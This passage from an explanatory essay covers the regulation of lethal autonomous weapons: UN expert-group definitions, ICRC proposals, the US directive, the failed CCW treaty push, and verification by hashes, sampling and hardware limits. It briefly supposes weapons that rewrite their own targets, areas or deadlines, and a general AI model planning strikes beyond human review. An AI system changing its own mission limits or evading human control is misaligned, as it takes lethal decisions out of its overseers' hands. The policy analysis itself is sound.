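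The UN experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines lethal autonomous weapons much more broadly. Its definition covers any functionally integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target's parameters. Without that clause, a government could argue that every weapon with a fixed task was exempt, since people always choose the target profile.

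| Definition | Harpy | Molniya, if the Ukrainian account is right | General AI system that plans a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (2018) | No: it doesn't learn | No: it doesn't learn in flight | No, if someone can switch it off |
| Britain (2011) | No | No | Yes |
| United States (2023) | Yes | Yes, unless the operators had picked out particular tanks | Only if it counts as part of a weapon |
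| UN draft (2025) | Yes | The same | Only if it counts as part of a weapon |

China's definition includes traits that would matter for existential risk, and a ban on weapons that nobody can stop and that keep extending their own abilities would be worthwhile. But the ban would not limit any weapon in use today.

### Writing the fixed task into law

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed making something close to the first premise of the fixed-task argument a legal duty. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. For all others, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

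The December draft included much of this. It said states should restrict the types of targets a system can attack by itself, as well as the duration, geographical scope and number of its attacks. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under these rules, the drone in the valley could attack only radars, only inside the valley and only until a set hour, and its software could not change those limits on its own.

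The limit on the number of attacks needs careful wording. A rule of one strike per drone would not restrict a munition that destroys itself when it strikes, and it would let a swarm of 1,000 drones make 1,000 strikes. The draft refers to "the scale of the operation", so a government that took it seriously would have to count the strikes of the whole swarm.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks states to restrict the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a machine trained to recognise the bus would not distinguish between the two trips. The restriction would permit the radar-hunting drone but forbid the Molniya's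 apparent task, because a propane tank is not military by nature. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

American and Russian diplomats cut more from the text in September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. They spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, with the cameras off and outside observers sent away, and removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

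The day before, the chair had removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript, he explains that he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The removal matters for enforcement because inspectors can visit a factory far more easily than a battlefield.

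The chair, In den Bosch, called the adopted text a "monumental result" when he presented it a week later, and said that it still required human judgment and control. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia agreed that humans must have control but wanted each state to decide its form. Under that approach, a state could decide that choosing the launch date was enough human control.

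### What the American directive requires

The United States has had its own rules since 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, as well as the limits on time and area described earlier. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The 2023 edition requires new approval if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings make it substantially different from the approved version.

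That last duty addresses the main way a fixed task could loosen. If engineers retrained a radar-hunting drone to attack lorries, the drone would need another review even with the same airframe and warhead.

But the directive has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that defend ships and bases don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so it would not restrain the self-copying agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

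It is also a department policy, not a law, so the department can rewrite it. President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, a period that ended on September 3. By late September the government had not published a new version, Xinhua reported, again citing The Washington Post. Several provisions of the 2023 edition resemble those that American diplomats had just helped to delete in Geneva. The Pentagon may drop them too, though a government can accept a rule for itself and still oppose it in an international text. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

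### 163 votes and a veto

In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for a ban. In 2023 he had asked for a treaty by the end of 2026. On August 25 he and the ICRC's president urged states to use November's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to move to negotiations.

Most governments were willing to negotiate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that support for negotiating on the basis of the experts' text had grown from 42 states a year earlier to more than 70. On October 29, 163 countries voted for negotiations in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair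 proposes* (2026).

A General Assembly vote can't start negotiations under the convention. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years instead.

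Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how even this failed. At about 2 a.m. on the conference's final day, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and to decide its legal status afterwards.

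According to Jurist, the conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC has the better case, because the experts had already spent three years on elements for an instrument whose status was undecided, and Russia and the United States can still veto a binding one in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners won bans on landmines and cluster munitions that way, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. Such a treaty might make the weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and a war between great powers is one of the main ways these weapons could contribute to an existential catastrophe.

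### Inspecting software

Suppose the great powers did sign, and promised that their loitering munitions would attack only radars. Inspectors visit a store of 10,000 munitions, of which 1% secretly have a profile that includes lorries. If they check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors could therefore catch a small amount of cheating fairly easily if the forbidden software were in the store during the inspection. But the army could load the lorry profile after they had left, which might take a few minutes per munition and would leave no outward sign. Inspectors who count nuclear warheads have an advantage here, because adding warheads to a missile force takes a lot of time and heavy equipment.

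Cryptography offers partial help. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A state could deposit the hash of its approved software with an international body without revealing the software. Inspectors could later check whether a munition still carried the approved version.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file. If the target profile is a neural network, inspectors would also have to test what it attacks, and a state at war won't want to lend them its best software. An army also has legitimate reasons to change profiles between missions, so the treaty couldn't freeze the whole file. In Ukraine, weapon makers update their software often to keep up with jamming, and each update would need a new hash and new tests.

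Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that states keep sealed records of each attack. If someone later alleged a violation, the accused state could open the record to show that a person had chosen the target, and a hash deposited at the time would prove that nobody had edited it since. This would work best for weapons with a radio link. A drone that flies without one and explodes destroys its own record, leaving only its orders and the software its owners say they loaded.

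### Limits in the hardware

The same convention set a precedent for building limits into weapons. Under rules agreed in 1996, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China accepted these rules, although none of them joined the complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

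The equivalent for a drone would be a separate clock that permanently disconnects the detonator after, say, two hours, no matter who is in command by then. This would barely limit the army's use of the drone, because its fuel lasts about as long.

An area limit is harder to build in. A locked chip could keep the warhead from arming outside the valley, but it needs the drone's location to do so. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the chip must rely on the drone's picture-matching software, which engineers will want to keep updating. A locked target profile would put the army at the greatest disadvantage, since the enemy can disguise its radars and the army could not respond without replacing the chip.

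Hardware limits also depend on the factory's design, and technicians could bypass the clock. Doing so on 100,000 drones would take time and involve many people, some of whom might reveal the work. Hardware limits therefore work best against a sudden change of orders, whether from a human plotter or a machine, and less well against a government that spends a year preparing to break the rules.

### Would armies keep the limits in a war?

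Sceptics say that armies don't give up useful weapons, and the history of submarines supports them. Under rules that the main naval powers accepted in the 1930s, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew in a place of safety. To do that it had to come to the surface, where even a lightly armed ship could sink it. Germany had abandoned the rules long before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and within hours of that attack the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

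A rule requiring human approval for every strike could fail in the same way. Getting approval would require a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and would take time, while the enemy's drones might not have to wait.

The ban on blinding lasers is the campaigners' favourite counterexample. States agreed to it in 1995, when a Chinese company was offering such a laser for sale and the US Army was developing one that could damage eyes. No army is known to have used the weapons on a large scale since. But few armies had come to rely on them, and the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they needed for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can injure eyes by accident.

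Violations of the ban on blinding lasers would also be easier to detect than violations of limits on autonomous weapons. Hundreds of soldiers with burned retinas would suggest that lasers had been used, but investigators couldn't tell from a crater whether a pilot or a program had chosen the target.

The laser ban suggests that states should look for limits that still allow the useful versions of a weapon. A ban on weapons that rewrite their own target, area or deadline has good prospects, because none of the weapons described earlier is known to do this and commanders dislike equipment that changes its mission without their knowledge. It is also the most important limit for keeping weapons from acting on goals of their own. A rule requiring a fixed expiry time should last for similar reasons. A ban on machines that hunt people is less likely to last in a war where most targets are infantry,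 however strong the moral case for it.

Those prospects could worsen quickly if an army found that drones that retrained themselves overnight hit twice as many targets. The ban on self-modification would then become as inconvenient as the submarine rules were.

### A general system that gives the orders

Rules for munitions might not apply to the software that commands them. Suppose a general-purpose model writes the target list for 1,000 drones, and each drone follows its list exactly. Nobody has broken the December draft's rule if "the system" means one drone, because that drone has not changed its own mission parameters. But the rule applies if the system includes the drones and the model, because together they have set their own parameters.

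In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the wording that determines which components count as part of a weapon system. He argues that under the earlier phrase "functionally integrated", a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. By the same test, a model that writes target lists might fall outside the definition if officers could write the lists by hand.

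The text that the experts adopted in September refers more loosely to weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch said that this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest weapon may attack, so the combination changes from one strike to the next. The definition also depends on what a combination can do. Read literally, it could therefore cover any program that might help choose targets, and states might have to review that program's legality as they would a new weapon's.

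The broad reading is better for keeping tasks fixed because it includes the model. But even under that reading, the definition covers only systems that work without intervention by their operator. A government could say that an officer who approves 1,000 targets with one click has intervened, so the system isn't covered. The provision that came closest to dealing with this required humans to review targets identified by AI, but American and Russian diplomats struck it out.

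The old British definition fits such a model well, because software that receives a "desired effect" from a commander and works out what to attack does something very like understanding higher-level intent. The definition was useless for regulating a Harpy, but a treaty could use the same idea in a separate rule requiring a named person to set the target types, area and deadline whenever software plans an attack. That rule would apply whether the software runs on the drone or in a data centre, and inspectors would need to see the orders as well as the weapons.
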